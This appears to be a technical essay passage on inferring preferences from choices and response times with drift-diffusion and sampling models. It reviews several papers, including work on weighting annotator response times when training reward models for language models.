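If the neighbour spends 0.4 seconds of his one-second average reading the road signs and moving his hand to the indicator, his decision takes only 0.6 seconds. Then v/a is 1.0 instead of 0.6, and the drift and the boundary are both 0.83. If the observer didn't subtract the 0.4 seconds, he would put the drift at 0.64 and the boundary at 1.07. He would therefore overestimate how cautious the neighbour is and underestimate how much the neighbour cares about which road he takes.

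More data would not fix this mistake, since every recorded time includes the same 0.4 seconds. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant in tasks with pictures, but that it may depend on the text when people have to read. If one option comes with a long description, people will respond more slowly however strong their preference is. An experimenter could show the descriptions first and start timing only when people are allowed to choose, but the recorded time would then leave out any comparing they did while reading.

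### How much times add when choices are scarce

The examples so far assume that the observer sees the same pair of options many times. In practice he may see each pair only once. This is common when developers train AI systems on human preferences, because they ask people to compare thousands of different pairs of outputs. The observer then has to assume that the reward depends on features of the options and combine what he learns from different pairs.

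Response times help most when one option is much better than the other. If a person picks the better option 99.8% of the time, an observer learns almost nothing about how much better it is from seeing her pick it again. But she still chooses faster as the difference grows. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when rewards are linear in the features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but far more slowly when the observer also uses response times.

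The table shows the size of the effect in the simplest case, where a single reward difference is unknown and the boundary is known to be 1. The numbers, calculated from their formulas for large samples, are roughly how many choices the observer needs to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1.

| Reward difference | Choice rate | Average decision time | Choices needed without times | Choices needed with times |
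|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 130 | 110 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 1,400 | 210 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 10,100 | 300 |

For close choices, the times add little. For the most lopsided ones, they replace more than 30 choices out of every 34.

Unfortunately, the savings are greatest where non-decision time distorts the estimates most. Suppose time is measured in seconds and an observer forgets to subtract 0.4 seconds of non-decision time. The ratio of average choice to average time is then 0.66 for a true difference of 1 and 1.36 for a true difference of 3, so the larger difference looks only about twice the smaller one instead of three times.

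There is also a practical difficulty, because the ratio requires the average time for each pair and the observer may have only one. Sawarni and colleagues deal with this by first making a rough estimate of the reward difference, r₀, and a prediction of the average time, d. They then look for the reward difference r that minimises the average of

(Y − (D − d)r₀ − r·d)²,

where Y is the choice, scored as +1 or −1, and D is the recorded decision time. For a single pair, the answer is

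r = (average Y − (average D − d)r₀)/d.

This estimate is exactly right if either the rough reward r₀ or the predicted time d is right. If both are wrong, the error depends on the product of the two mistakes. For example, if r₀ is 10% too low and d is 10% too short, the estimate is off by about 1%. Statisticians call a method with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

Sawarni and colleagues state that their method is similarly insensitive to small mistakes about non-decision time. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a delay left in every recorded time raises the average of D and lowers the estimate proportionally. An experimenter would do better to measure the delay than to rely on the method to tolerate it.

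In tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including a task with images, the method consistently beat methods that use only choices. These tests are good evidence that the estimates are accurate if people behave as the model assumes, but weaker evidence that people behave that way.

Echenique and colleagues avoid predicting the average time at all. They look for the function g that minimises the average of

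D·g²/2 − Y·g.

When the average choice is 0.6 and the average time is one second, this is smallest at g = 0.6, which is the ratio v/a. The observer doesn't need to know how the times are distributed. To predict times as well as choices, he can fit a logistic model to the choices alone, which gives the product av, and combine it with v/a to recover both the drift v and the boundary a.

They applied this to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. They fitted the model to 100 of each person's choices and used it to predict another 40. On average, it predicted 6% of the new choices incorrectly. It did better than both a model fitted to choices alone and a race model, in which each option has its own process and the first to finish determines the choice.

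Using response times also raised the estimated discount factors, meaning that people seemed more patient than their choices alone suggested. Echenique and colleagues argue that we should trust these estimates more because the model that uses response times also predicts better. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since nobody knows these people's true discount factors.

There is a hint that the model did not get the times quite right. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted average. In a drift-diffusion model with the right parameters, the figure should be closer to 80%, so the model probably predicted more variation than there was. (Formal tests of the model are a separate matter.)

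### Revealing a preference without assuming a noise distribution

Everything so far assumes that the noise has a particular shape. Without such an assumption, an observer who knows only choice rates can't even tell which option a person prefers on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that an observer who also knows response times can sometimes tell.

The response-time method assumes that on each occasion a person experiences the difference in reward between two options, x and y, as the true difference plus noise. The person picks whichever option seems better at that moment, and chooses faster when the experienced difference is larger. The noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero, and the observer doesn't need to know how much faster people choose when the difference is larger.

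The observer then checks the choices at every possible deadline. He counts the choices made within half a second, within one second, within two, and so on. If x has been chosen at least as often as y in every one of these counts, he can conclude that the person prefers x, or at worst is indifferent. In symbols, the condition is

P · F_x(t) ≥ (1 − P) · F_y(t) for every time t,

where P is the share of choices that go to x, and F_x(t) and F_y(t) are the shares of x choices and y choices made by time t.

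Each deadline corresponds to some size of difference, w, because only differences larger than w produce choices that fast. If x leads at every deadline, then for every w, the person feels that x is better by more than w at least as often as they feel that y is better by more than w. The average difference is the probability that x feels better by more than w, added up over all w, minus the same sum for y. This can't be negative, so x is at least as good as y on average.

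The driver usually picks the bridge, although occasional accidents make it slower on average than the tunnel. An accident delays her by far more than a clear bridge saves, so if she decides faster when the difference in travel time is larger, she will make her tunnel choices more quickly than her bridge choices. The tunnel will then lead at the early deadlines and the bridge at the late ones, so neither road will meet the condition. The observer will draw no conclusion, which is better than concluding that she prefers the bridge.

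The same thing happens with the person who usually turns down a 1-in-20 gamble, although on average he values it slightly more than the sure payment. The distribution that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give implies that his fastest choices would mostly be gambles. An observer who checked the response times would therefore not conclude from his frequent refusals that he prefers the sure payment.

The condition applies more often than its caution might suggest. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the better option always meets it when the noise is symmetric. This includes the logistic rule, so an observer who believes in that rule loses nothing by using the condition instead. The condition also holds for drift-diffusion models, whether the boundary stays constant or shrinks over time. Random variation in response times usually doesn't invalidate it either, if that variation is independent of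 the reward difference.

If the observer assumes that the noise is symmetric, he can also rank options that the person has never compared. Suppose a woman usually picks both tea and coffee over water. Choice rates alone don't show whether she prefers tea or coffee unless the observer assumes that the noise is the same in both comparisons. With response times, he can find the time within which she picks tea on half of all trials, including the trials on which she picks water. If she picks tea over water on 80% of trials, this is the time within which she makes 62.5% of her tea choices. He does the same for coffee. She prefers the drink with the shorter time.

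*Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2023) tested this method on two datasets in which people faced the same gambles repeatedly. The method correctly predicted 76% and 72% of choices in held-out pairs. The standard methods, which assume a formula for the value of money and a distribution for the noise, predicted at most 60% and 59%. An earlier test on choices between snacks reached 81%.

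Response times may not account for all of these large improvements. If a person usually picks gamble A over the reference option and usually picks the reference option over gamble B, the method ranks A above B without using the times. It also avoids assuming a formula for the value of money, which could help by itself. To predict exact choice rates, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added the assumption that the noise has the same shape for every pair, and the advantage over standard methods disappeared.

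Ranking options in this way also assumes that the same relationship between difference and speed applies to every pair. This would fail if the neighbour needed more evidence to decide about ferries. Suppose his drift is 0.5 and his boundary is 3 for the bridge against the ferry, while his drift is 0.39 and his boundary is 1.03 for the bridge against the tunnel. He has picked the bridge on half of all trials after about 4.6 seconds in the first comparison and 1.2 seconds in the second. Because the first choice is slower, the method would place the ferry closer to the bridge and rank it above the tunnel. But he likes the ferry less than the tunnel, and is slower only because he needs more evidence before choosing.

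### When a fast choice means only a small budget

When people draw one sample and stop, their response times may carry no information about how strong their preferences are. The woman in the earlier example imagines one outcome per choice, and 90% of the time she takes a sure £5 over a 10% chance of £100, although the gamble is worth twice as much to her. If each choice takes her a second, whatever she imagines, her response times are the same for strong and weak preferences.

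Raising the prize would change neither her choices nor her speed, so the observer cannot use her response times to measure how strong her preference is. An observer who fitted a drift-diffusion model would find a drift of 0.94 towards the £5, compared with the neighbour's 0.64 towards the bridge. The observer would wrongly conclude that she prefers the £5, and that her preference is stronger than the neighbour's.

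The condition of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doesn't prevent the observer's mistake here. Her gambles and her safe choices are equally fast, so at every deadline she has chosen the £5 more often than the gamble, which easily meets the condition. He would wrongly conclude that she prefers the £5, even without assuming anything about the shape of the noise.

The assumption that larger differences lead to faster choices fails here. When she imagines a win, the gamble is £95 better than the £5, and when she imagines a loss, it is £5 worse. If the larger difference made her choose faster, she would take the gamble faster than the £5, so the £5 would trail at the early deadlines and the observer would rightly hold back. But one sample takes the same time whatever its content, so he gets no such warning. Random variation in her response times would not help, since it would affect both kinds of choice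 equally.

The meaning of a fast choice depends on the stopping rule. Under the threshold rule, a person chooses quickly when the samples agree, which is more likely when one option is clearly better. Under the fixed-budget rule, a fast choice shows only that the person drew few samples.

Response times can still be useful under a fixed budget if the observer combines them with choice rates. Suppose the neighbour averages amounts, the bridge's advantage is half the standard deviation of his samples, and each sample takes a quarter of a second. On hurried days he draws one sample and chooses the bridge 69% of the time. On relaxed days he draws nine samples over 2.25 seconds and chooses it 93% of the time. An observer who looked only at speed would think he liked the bridge more on hurried days, while one who looked only at choice rates would think the opposite.

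The drift-diffusion equations give a drift of 0.79 for the neighbour's hurried days and 0.71 for his relaxed ones. Both are below the true value of 1.0 because the equations assume the wrong stopping rule, but they are close enough to suggest that his preference hasn't changed much. The two errors nearly cancel because nine times as many samples take nine times as long. The method works for the neighbour because his samples vary symmetrically around their average, but not for the woman, whose single samples favour the worse option nine times out of ten.

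Response times can suggest which rule a person follows. If she takes just as long over easy choices as over close ones, she probably fixes her budget in advance. Most people are faster on easy choices. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani review evidence of this for questions ranging from which of two numbers is larger to which colour people like better, and report the same pattern for choices between gambles. This favours something like the threshold rule, at least on average. But someone who glances at two options, sees that they are close and decides to draw more samples would also be slower on close choices.

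A second sign comes from comparing fast and slow choices between the same two options. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) points out that if something unrelated to the evidence determines when a person stops, her slower choices should be more accurate, because she has seen more evidence. The neighbour's choices on hurried and relaxed days follow this pattern. If he instead used a constant threshold, he would be equally accurate at every speed. But in many experiments slower choices are less accurate, which neither of these simple rules can explain.

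### When the person is unsure how much is at stake

*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) explains the slow mistakes by changing the assumption about what the person knows. A constant boundary is sensible if she knows how much better one option is, but not which one it is. That assumption may be reasonable in experiments where dots on a screen drift left or right at a known speed. *Testing the Drift Diffusion Model* (2022) draws the same contrast between such tasks, which have an objectively correct answer, and choices between things like snacks, where the drift depends on how much the person likes each one.

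A person choosing between two snacks usually doesn't know in advance how much she will prefer one to the other. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that she is uncertain about the reward from each option, and that every second of thought reduces her payoff by the same amount. If the evidence still barely favours either option after a long time, she can infer that they are probably about equally good. More thought is then hardly worthwhile, so she should choose on less evidence than she would have required at the start. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best boundary, the amount of evidence she should require, eventually shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to one over the time spent.

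This explains why slow choices are less accurate. They tend to be the ones where the evidence was weak or the options were close. Across many decisions, this outweighs the accuracy she gains from having more information, provided that her expectations about the options were correct to begin with. For a single pair of options, accuracy doesn't have to fall steadily as she takes longer, because her best boundary doesn't have to fall steadily either.

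The observer can infer the boundary from the data. If b(t) is its height at time t, the odds that a choice made then is correct are exp(2v·b(t)). Suppose the neighbour takes the bridge on 80% of trips when he decides after one second and on 67% when he decides after three. The log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.69, so his boundary has halved. The drift-diffusion equations used earlier no longer apply exactly, because they assume a constant boundary height a.

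The shrinking boundary also makes slow choices harder to interpret. A man who takes the bridge after ten seconds has collected as much evidence as if he had taken it after one when the boundary is constant, but when it shrinks, he may have collected almost none and decided that the choice wasn't worth more thought. He may also think for longer in a strange city, where he expects the roads to differ a lot, than he would at home, even if the difference in reward between the two roads is the same.

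Fudenberg and colleagues compared several boundaries on data from a snack experiment. An approximation to the best boundary described more people than a constant boundary or one that shrank exponentially. The participants had rated the snacks beforehand, so the researchers could call a choice correct if it went to the higher-rated snack. An observer trying to learn what people value may have no such ratings. He can instead treat the option a person picks more often as correct, but this would be a mistake for the woman who keeps taking the £5.

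Fudenberg and colleagues show that assuming people stop at the best possible time does very little by itself to narrow down what the observer can infer. If the penalty for thinking can change in any way from one second to the next, almost any pattern of choices and response times is optimal for some pattern of penalties. The observer also has to assume something about the penalties.

*Identification and Welfare Evaluation in Sequential Sampling Models* (Duraj and Lin, 2022) shows what an observer can learn from a person's decision times and choices across many sets of options. If she incurs a constant cost for each period she spends gathering evidence, he can recover that cost and her initial beliefs. If she instead discounts later rewards by a constant factor, he can recover that factor and her initial beliefs. In both cases, he doesn't need to know what evidence she gathers or how informative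 it is. If she draws repeatedly from the same source, he can treat decision time as the number of draws and the constant cost as the cost per sample.

The method adds a sure reward to the options and varies its size. Intuitively, someone who loses more by waiting will immediately accept a smaller sure reward. When each period of deliberation reduces a person's utility by the same amount, the observer can also plot how often that person rejects the sure reward against its size. The area under this curve is the value to that person of facing the original options, minus the utility lost by deliberating.

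Part of this carries over to a woman who only imagines outcomes. Suppose her only alternative to a sure amount is a 10% chance of £100. With one sample, she turns down any sure amount below £100 a tenth of the time, so the area is £10, which is what the gamble is worth to her. The area would be the same with five samples or fifty, because it equals the average of her sample averages. The observer can therefore find the gamble's value without knowing how many samples she draws, if he knows that she values every pound equally and samples in proportion to her beliefs.

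He goes wrong if he uses the area to judge how well she chooses. Duraj and Lin assume that the person gathers real evidence about the world and makes the best use of it. Suppose the original options are the gamble and the £5, and that one sample costs her almost nothing. She will always turn down a sure amount below £5, and will turn down one between £5 and £100 a tenth of the time, so the area is £14.50. But she ends up with only £5.50 on average, because she takes the gamble, which is worth £10, a tenth of the time and the £5 otherwise. The area would be correct if imagining a win meant that the gamble was about to pay out.

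## Pooling response times from many people

An observer can work out the neighbour's drift and boundary because the neighbour makes the same trip again and again. Companies that train language models on human preferences rarely have such repeated choices from one person. They show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict these judgments by giving every answer a score. Each annotator may judge only a few pairs, and the data often don't show who judged what. The company usually wants the average reward over everybody, but an estimate of it from choices alone can have even the wrong sign.

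Suppose many people each choose once between the same two answers, and everyone has a boundary of 1. For 40% of them the first answer is much better (a drift of 2), and for the other 60% the second is somewhat better (a drift of −1). The average drift is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the first answer is better on average. But 98% of the first group and 12% of the second pick it, so it gets 46% of all choices. An observer who fits one logistic rule to everybody will estimate the average drift at −0.07, and collecting more choices will make him more confident in that estimate without correcting its sign.

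The mistake arises because people with a strong preference already choose the same option almost every time, so an even stronger preference barely changes the choice rate. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, cite earlier proofs that reward models trained on pooled choices have this fault in general. With unlimited data, these models rank options by the Borda rule rather than by average reward. The Borda rule scores each option by how often it beats the others.

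Response times contain some of the missing information. In the example, people with a drift of 2 take 0.48 seconds on average and the others take 0.76. But dividing the average choice by the average decision time, which worked for the neighbour, fails here because in a mixed group that ratio isn't the average of the drifts. The average choice is −0.071 and the average time is 0.65 seconds, so the ratio is −0.11, which still has the wrong sign.

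### Finding the boundary in the fastest responses

Echenique and colleagues let each person have a different drift but assume that everyone shares the same boundary, a, which the observer doesn't know. The observer can learn a from the fastest responses but not from choices, because choices depend only on a multiplied by the drift.

Someone responds very fast when random noise carries the evidence to a boundary almost at once. The drift has had little time to act, so the probability of such a response depends mostly on the distance to the boundary. In the example, a response at a tenth of a second is about twice as likely from a person with a drift of 2 as from one with a drift of −1. Doubling the distance to the boundary would make that response hundreds of thousands of times less likely for either person.

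To pick out the fastest responses, the observer computes exp(−λt) for every response time t and averages the results. This average, L(λ), is called the Laplace transform of the response times. With λ = 50, a response at 0.1 seconds contributes 0.007 and a response at one second contributes practically nothing. For large λ,

−ln L(λ) ≈ a√(2λ) − C,

where C depends on how the drifts vary across people. Dividing by √(2λ) gives the boundary in the limit, but C fades slowly. With unlimited responses from the example population, λ = 50 would give 0.86 instead of 1.

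Echenique and colleagues remove most of this error by repeating the calculation at 4λ. The first term doubles and C stays the same, so subtracting the first result from the second leaves a√(2λ). In the example, this gives 0.99. The observer can't choose a very large λ, because the average would then depend on a handful of responses. Their rule sets λ to about 51 for a million responses, and they acknowledge that the boundary estimate converges slowly.

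Relying on the fastest responses also makes the method very sensitive to non-decision time. If everyone in the example took an extra 0.4 seconds to read and press a button, the same calculation at λ = 50 would put the boundary at 7 instead of 1, and a larger λ would make the error worse. Echenique and colleagues give a version that uses λ, 4λ and 9λ to estimate both the delay and the boundary. This version assumes that the delay is the same for everyone, which is a strong assumption when people are reading text.

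### Weighting each choice by its speed

Once he has the boundary, the observer scores each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time:

w(t) = Σ (c²/t − 1) · exp(−c²/(2t)) / Σ ± c · exp(−c²/(2t)).

Both sums run over c = a, 3a, 5a and so on, and the signs in the lower one alternate, starting with plus. For fast responses the weight is close to a/t − 1/a. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 3 for a choice made after a quarter of a second, 1 after half a second, and 0.004 after two seconds.

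The average of the weighted choices equals the average drift. In the drift-diffusion model, a person's choice and response time are independent once we fix the drift and the boundary, so within each group the average weighted choice is the average choice times the average weight. For people with a drift of 2, this is 0.96 × 2.07, or about 2. For people with a drift of −1, it is −0.76 × 1.31, or about −1. Pooling the groups therefore gives 0.2, the average drift.

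Echenique and colleagues prove that the same formula works for every drift and that no other smooth function of response time does. The observer doesn't need to know how preferences vary across people, who they are, or how they would choose a second time, but he needs a fair number of people. In the example, the weighted choices have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so even if he knew the boundary, he would need about 600 people for an average of 0.2 to be two standard errors above zero.

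If people judge different pairs, each weighted choice is a noisy measurement of one person's drift for one pair. The observer can regress these measurements on the options' features, such as length or politeness, to estimate the average value people place on each feature.

### How well the weights work

Echenique and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people who behaved exactly as the model assumes. In one simulation, the boundary was 1.25 and the drifts were spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.75, with an average of 0.25. The choice-only method was given the true boundary, but its error still stopped shrinking as the number of people rose from a thousand to a million. The calculated limit of its estimate is about 0.22. The error of the weighted estimate kept falling, even though that method also had to estimate the boundary. The pattern was the same when options had four features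 and people's values for those features followed any of four distributions.

They then used real data from an experiment that Echenique, Fallah and Jordan analysed in 2025, in which 98 people chose between sooner and later payments. The data included response times. They fitted preferences to each person separately, averaged them, and treated this average as the truth. They then hid who made each choice, drew up to 5,000 of the 13,793 choices at random, and tried to recover the average.

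Each method's score was the cosine similarity between its estimate and the target, which is 1 when the estimate gives money and delay the right relative importance. The choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, about six or seven degrees from the target, and the weighted method reached about 0.998, or about four degrees. Weighting improved the estimate only slightly because the choice-only estimate was already close.

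This test also leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the estimate. And the target came from choices alone, so each person contributed their drift multiplied by their boundary. If some participants were more cautious than others, the target gave the more cautious participants' preferences more weight than an average of drifts would.

The researchers also used the recorded times without subtracting non-decision time, which probably inflated the boundary. With a large boundary, the weight is roughly proportional to one over the response time. The improvement may therefore show only that giving fast choices more weight is useful, not that the model is right.

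### When a quick person has a small budget

A shared boundary is a strong assumption for people who deliberate with few samples. One annotator may stop when an answer leads by one sample, while another waits for a lead of three. Such differences may be systematic, since Jacob and colleagues estimated that stronger chess players searched for longer. In a pool of single choices, an annotator who answers quickly may have a strong preference or a small budget, but every quick answer is weighted as a sign of a strong preference.

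Echenique and colleagues show that when boundaries differ between people, their boundary estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the population, because the least cautious people give nearly all of the fastest responses. The observer then weights everyone's choices as if they came from the least cautious people. More cautious people respond later, so their choices get far too little weight.

Suppose half of the annotators have a boundary of 1 and slightly prefer the second answer, with a drift of −0.5. The other half have a boundary of 2 and prefer the first answer more strongly, with a drift of 1. The average drift is 0.25. With weights for a boundary of 1, the hasty half contribute their correct average of −0.5, but the cautious half contribute 0.14 instead of 1. The estimate is −0.18, so the observer concludes that the second answer is better. If he had ignored response times, he would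 have seen that 63% of people chose the first answer and got the sign right. (These figures are calculated from the formulas.)

The distortion can be even larger when people decide in advance how many samples to draw. Suppose two annotators have the same preference, but a hurried one draws one sample in 0.25 seconds and a relaxed one draws nine in 2.25 seconds. With a boundary of 1, the hurried annotator's choice would count about 2,000 times as much as the relaxed one's, although it would be less reliable.

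If the boundaries fall within a narrow range, the error is small. If they vary with something observable, such as the type of task or the annotation website, Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group. But they state that one choice per person is not enough to learn individual boundaries when both drifts and boundaries vary freely. Asking each annotator several questions would help, because the observer could then check who slows down on close questions.

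Sawarni and colleagues make the stronger assumption that everyone has the same reward function. They note that the boundary depends on both the task and the individual, and that when it is unknown, their method recovers the reward divided by the boundary. Dividing by the boundary only changes the reward's scale for a single person, but in a group of people with different boundaries, it makes the more cautious ones look as if they care less.

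### Comparing times only within groups

If people's speeds vary for reasons unrelated to preference, an observer can avoid comparing one person's times with another's. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, such as all the comparisons by one annotator. It assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it doesn't need a drift-diffusion model or any formula that turns seconds into reward.

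Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. It then trains a reward model so that the winning answer's margin over the losing one tends to be larger in the faster comparisons. The method also puts an extra item with a margin of zero at the end of each ranking, which pushes every winner's margin above zero.

For two comparisons with margins s₁ and s₂, the model gives this ranking a probability of

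[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)].

The first factor is the probability that the first comparison ranks highest, and the second is the probability that the other ranks above the zero item. If the faster comparison has a margin of 2 and the slower one a margin of 1, the product is 49%. If the margins are swapped, it is 22%, so training favours the first arrangement. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the logistic rule, and the method learns from the choice alone.

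Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on simulated choices and response times from five groups of annotators who worked at different speeds. ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as a choice-only model to reach the same accuracy. When a drift-diffusion model generated the data, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for the choice-only model.

Grouping the response times was essential. When the researchers ranked all the times together, accuracy in the same simulation fell to 69.9%, which is worse than ignoring the times. In their tables, this pooled version does worse than the choice-only model in all three simulations, although Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as slightly better than the baseline.

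They then used real annotation times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers written by language models. Four annotators judged each pair, and the researchers trained on one of the four judgments. They grouped comparisons by annotator and text length, and compared response times with other possible signs of a strong preference. The table gives scores on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, averaged over 30 runs.

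| What determined the ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| No ranking (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Real response times | 47.2% |
| Annotator's stated strength, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Using real response times worked no better than using random numbers, and worse than using only the choices. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, real times did raise accuracy from 70.9% to 72.4%, but random rankings raised it to 72.2%, so little of the gain can be credited to the times.

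The gain from agreement shows that the method can benefit from a good measure of preference strength. But measuring agreement takes more annotation, because several people must judge every pair. It also gives the model information from annotators whose choices aren't in the choice-only model's data. That extra information doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, since using the same agreement scores as target probabilities in the logistic model raised its score by only 0.5 points.

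The other evidence for using response times to train AI systems comes from simulations. In experiments with simulated robots and vehicles, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by differences in known reward and used no human response times. Sawarni and colleagues used real images and captions in their largest test, but took the rewards from an existing scoring model and simulated both the choices and the response times.

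### Reading time and text length

The MultiPref times were poor measures of deliberation because they covered everything an annotator did for a pair, including rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating how strong the preference was, and justifying it. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a simpler task, in which timing stops when a person makes a single choice, might give better results.

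The response time would still include reading time. An annotator who reads four words a second takes 100 seconds to read two 200-word answers and 150 seconds to read two 300-word answers. Even if a close choice takes five seconds longer than an easy one, the difference in reading time is ten times as large.

In MultiPref, a typical annotator's response times had a correlation of 0.47 with text length. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among annotators as a stand-in for preference strength. The correlation between response time and agreement was −0.05 overall and −0.08 within a typical annotator. Quicker choices went with more agreement, as expected, but the relationship was very weak.

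Comparing only texts of similar length did not help, and weakened the correlation to −0.05 again. Annotators agreed slightly less about longer texts, so part of the information in response times about preference strength came from text length, which the observer could have measured by counting words.

Some fast responses may also come from people who aren't reading carefully. When the researchers compared times across all annotators without grouping, the results on new MultiPref comparisons were worse than with random rankings. They suggest that habitually fast annotators may give poor judgments, which the method wrongly treats as strong preferences. Grouping by annotator keeps these people's responses from ranking above everyone else's, but it doesn't improve their judgments.

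### Whose noise sets the unit

An observer who has solved all these problems and knows everyone's drift exactly still can't treat the average drift as an average reward unless everyone's noise is the same.

Each drift is measured in units of that person's own noise, and choices and response times can't show how large the noise is. If the noise differs between people, averaging their drifts can pick the wrong answer for the group. Suppose the first answer is better by 1 for one annotator, whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the second is better by 2 for another, whose noise has a standard deviation of 4. Their drifts are 1 and −0.5, so the average drift favours the first answer even though the second has the higher average reward.

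Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Echenique and colleagues present response times as a way around this problem in voting theory. Averaging rewards avoids the problem, but only if one person's rewards are comparable with another's. Response times help to measure how strong a person's preference is relative to that person's own noise, but the comparison between people comes from assuming that their noise is equal.

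That assumption is especially problematic when the noise comes from sampling. If a person cares twice as much about every outcome, the average advantage and its spread across samples both double, so the drift doesn't change. Two people can therefore have the same drift even if the choice matters far more to one of them, and an average of drifts will count them equally.

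## Changing the stakes or the time allowed

An experimenter can multiply every payoff in a choice by the same number, m, and see whether the person's choices change. This tests whether the noise in those choices grows with the rewards, as it does when the noise comes from sampling.

Under a logistic rule with fixed noise τ, multiplying the stakes by m changes the log-odds of choosing option A from (r_A − r_B)/τ to m(r_A − r_B)/τ. A person who picks the better option on two thirds of trials has odds of 2 to 1. Doubling the stakes squares these odds to 4 to 1, or 80% of trials, and multiplying the stakes by ten raises them to about 1,000 to 1.

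If every payoff is multiplied by the same amount, someone with a fixed sample budget will choose each option as often as before, because the same option still looks better in her samples. The woman who draws five samples takes a 10% chance of £100 over a sure £5 in 41% of cases, and she will take a 10% chance of £1,000 over a sure £50 just as often.

Both predictions depend on how reward grows with money. The log-odds are multiplied by m only if reward is proportional to money. If reward is the square root of money, doubling the payoffs multiplies the log-odds by 1.41, and the man's rate rises to 73% instead of 80%. The fixed-budget prediction holds if reward is the square root or any other power of money, because all rewards still grow by the same factor. It can fail if reward levels off at large sums. To someone who rarely sees such money, £10,000 may be less than five times as good as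 £500. One imagined win in five samples would then no longer beat a sure £500, and if she needed two, she would gamble only 8% of the time. An observer might wrongly think the higher stakes had changed how she deliberates.

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) avoid this problem by paying people in probability points, each of which adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize. According to expected utility theory, 20 points are worth twice as much as 10, however the person values money.

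Someone who deliberates with few samples could undo this precaution by imagining whether the points pay off. With 5 points at stake, a single imagined draw would win nothing 95% of the time, and she would have to guess between her options. Her accuracy would then rise with the stakes even though she always drew one sample.

### What higher stakes do to the budget

People may also think harder when more depends on the choice. To see by how much, suppose that a right choice pays m, a wrong one pays nothing, and each sample costs c, if only in effort. If all values of p are equally likely, as Vul and colleagues assume, someone who draws an odd number k of samples is right with probability

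3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)).

Two more samples raise this by 1/(2(k + 2)(k + 4)) and cost 2c, so they are worthwhile when m/c is more than 4(k + 2)(k + 4). If a sample costs a penny, the first is worth taking once the prize exceeds 6p. Three samples become better than one at 60p, five better than three at £1.40, and seven better than five at £2.52.

The best number of samples grows roughly with the square root of the stakes. Raising the prize from £1 to £100 would increase that number from 3 to 49, but would increase accuracy only from 70% to 74.5%. Large stakes should therefore affect the time people take much more than their accuracy.

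This prediction holds only if the gap in reward between right and wrong choices widens as the payoffs grow. If a person's reward is the logarithm of money, £1,000 is better than £500 by as much as £100 is better than £50, so multiplying both payoffs by ten would give them no reason to think harder.

A person's budget also gives some evidence of how much the choice matters to them, which can't be inferred from drift. With the thresholds above, someone who draws three samples values being right 60 to 140 times as much as avoiding one sample, and someone who draws seven values it 252 to 396 times as much. If a sample is equally burdensome for both, the second person cares at least 1.8 times as much about being right, but they may instead draw more samples because they find thinking easier.

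Things are different if time is the only cost and the person wants the most reward per unit time. Let R(k) be the average reward from a choice with k samples when m is 1, let A be the time an action takes, and let s be the time a sample takes. The reward per unit time is

m · R(k)/(A + k · s).

Raising m multiplies this by the same factor for every k, so the best k doesn't change. Someone who earns ten times as much from each choice also loses ten times as much by being slow. This holds only if every reward grows by the same factor, as happens when reward is proportional to money or to a power of money.

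Stakes affect the best number of samples when they vary from trial to trial. Suppose an action takes as long as 20 samples, and that a right choice gains the stake while a wrong one loses it. Three samples are best if every choice is worth 1, and also if every choice is worth 10. But if half the choices are worth 1 and half are worth 10, it is best to draw one sample for the small choices and five for the large ones. (These figures are calculated from the formulas.) An experimenter who wants to see people change how many samples they draw should therefore mix the stakes and announce them before each choice.

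### Why the observer needs response times as well

Suppose the observer doubles the stakes, and the man's rate of choosing the better option rises from 67% to 80%. The logistic rule with fixed noise predicts exactly this rise. The threshold rule also predicts it if two thirds of his samples favour the better option and the higher stakes lead him to wait for a lead of two samples instead of one. Observing more choices at the same two stakes would not show which explanation is correct.

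Response times easily distinguish them, because under the threshold rule his average number of samples rises from 1 to 3.6. If the higher stakes had instead doubled his drift and left his boundary unchanged, his decisions would have become about 10% faster.

The observer still has to allow for reading time. If a sample takes a quarter of a second and the man spends a second reading the options, drawing 3.6 times as many samples raises his recorded time by only 52%, from 1.25 to 1.9 seconds.

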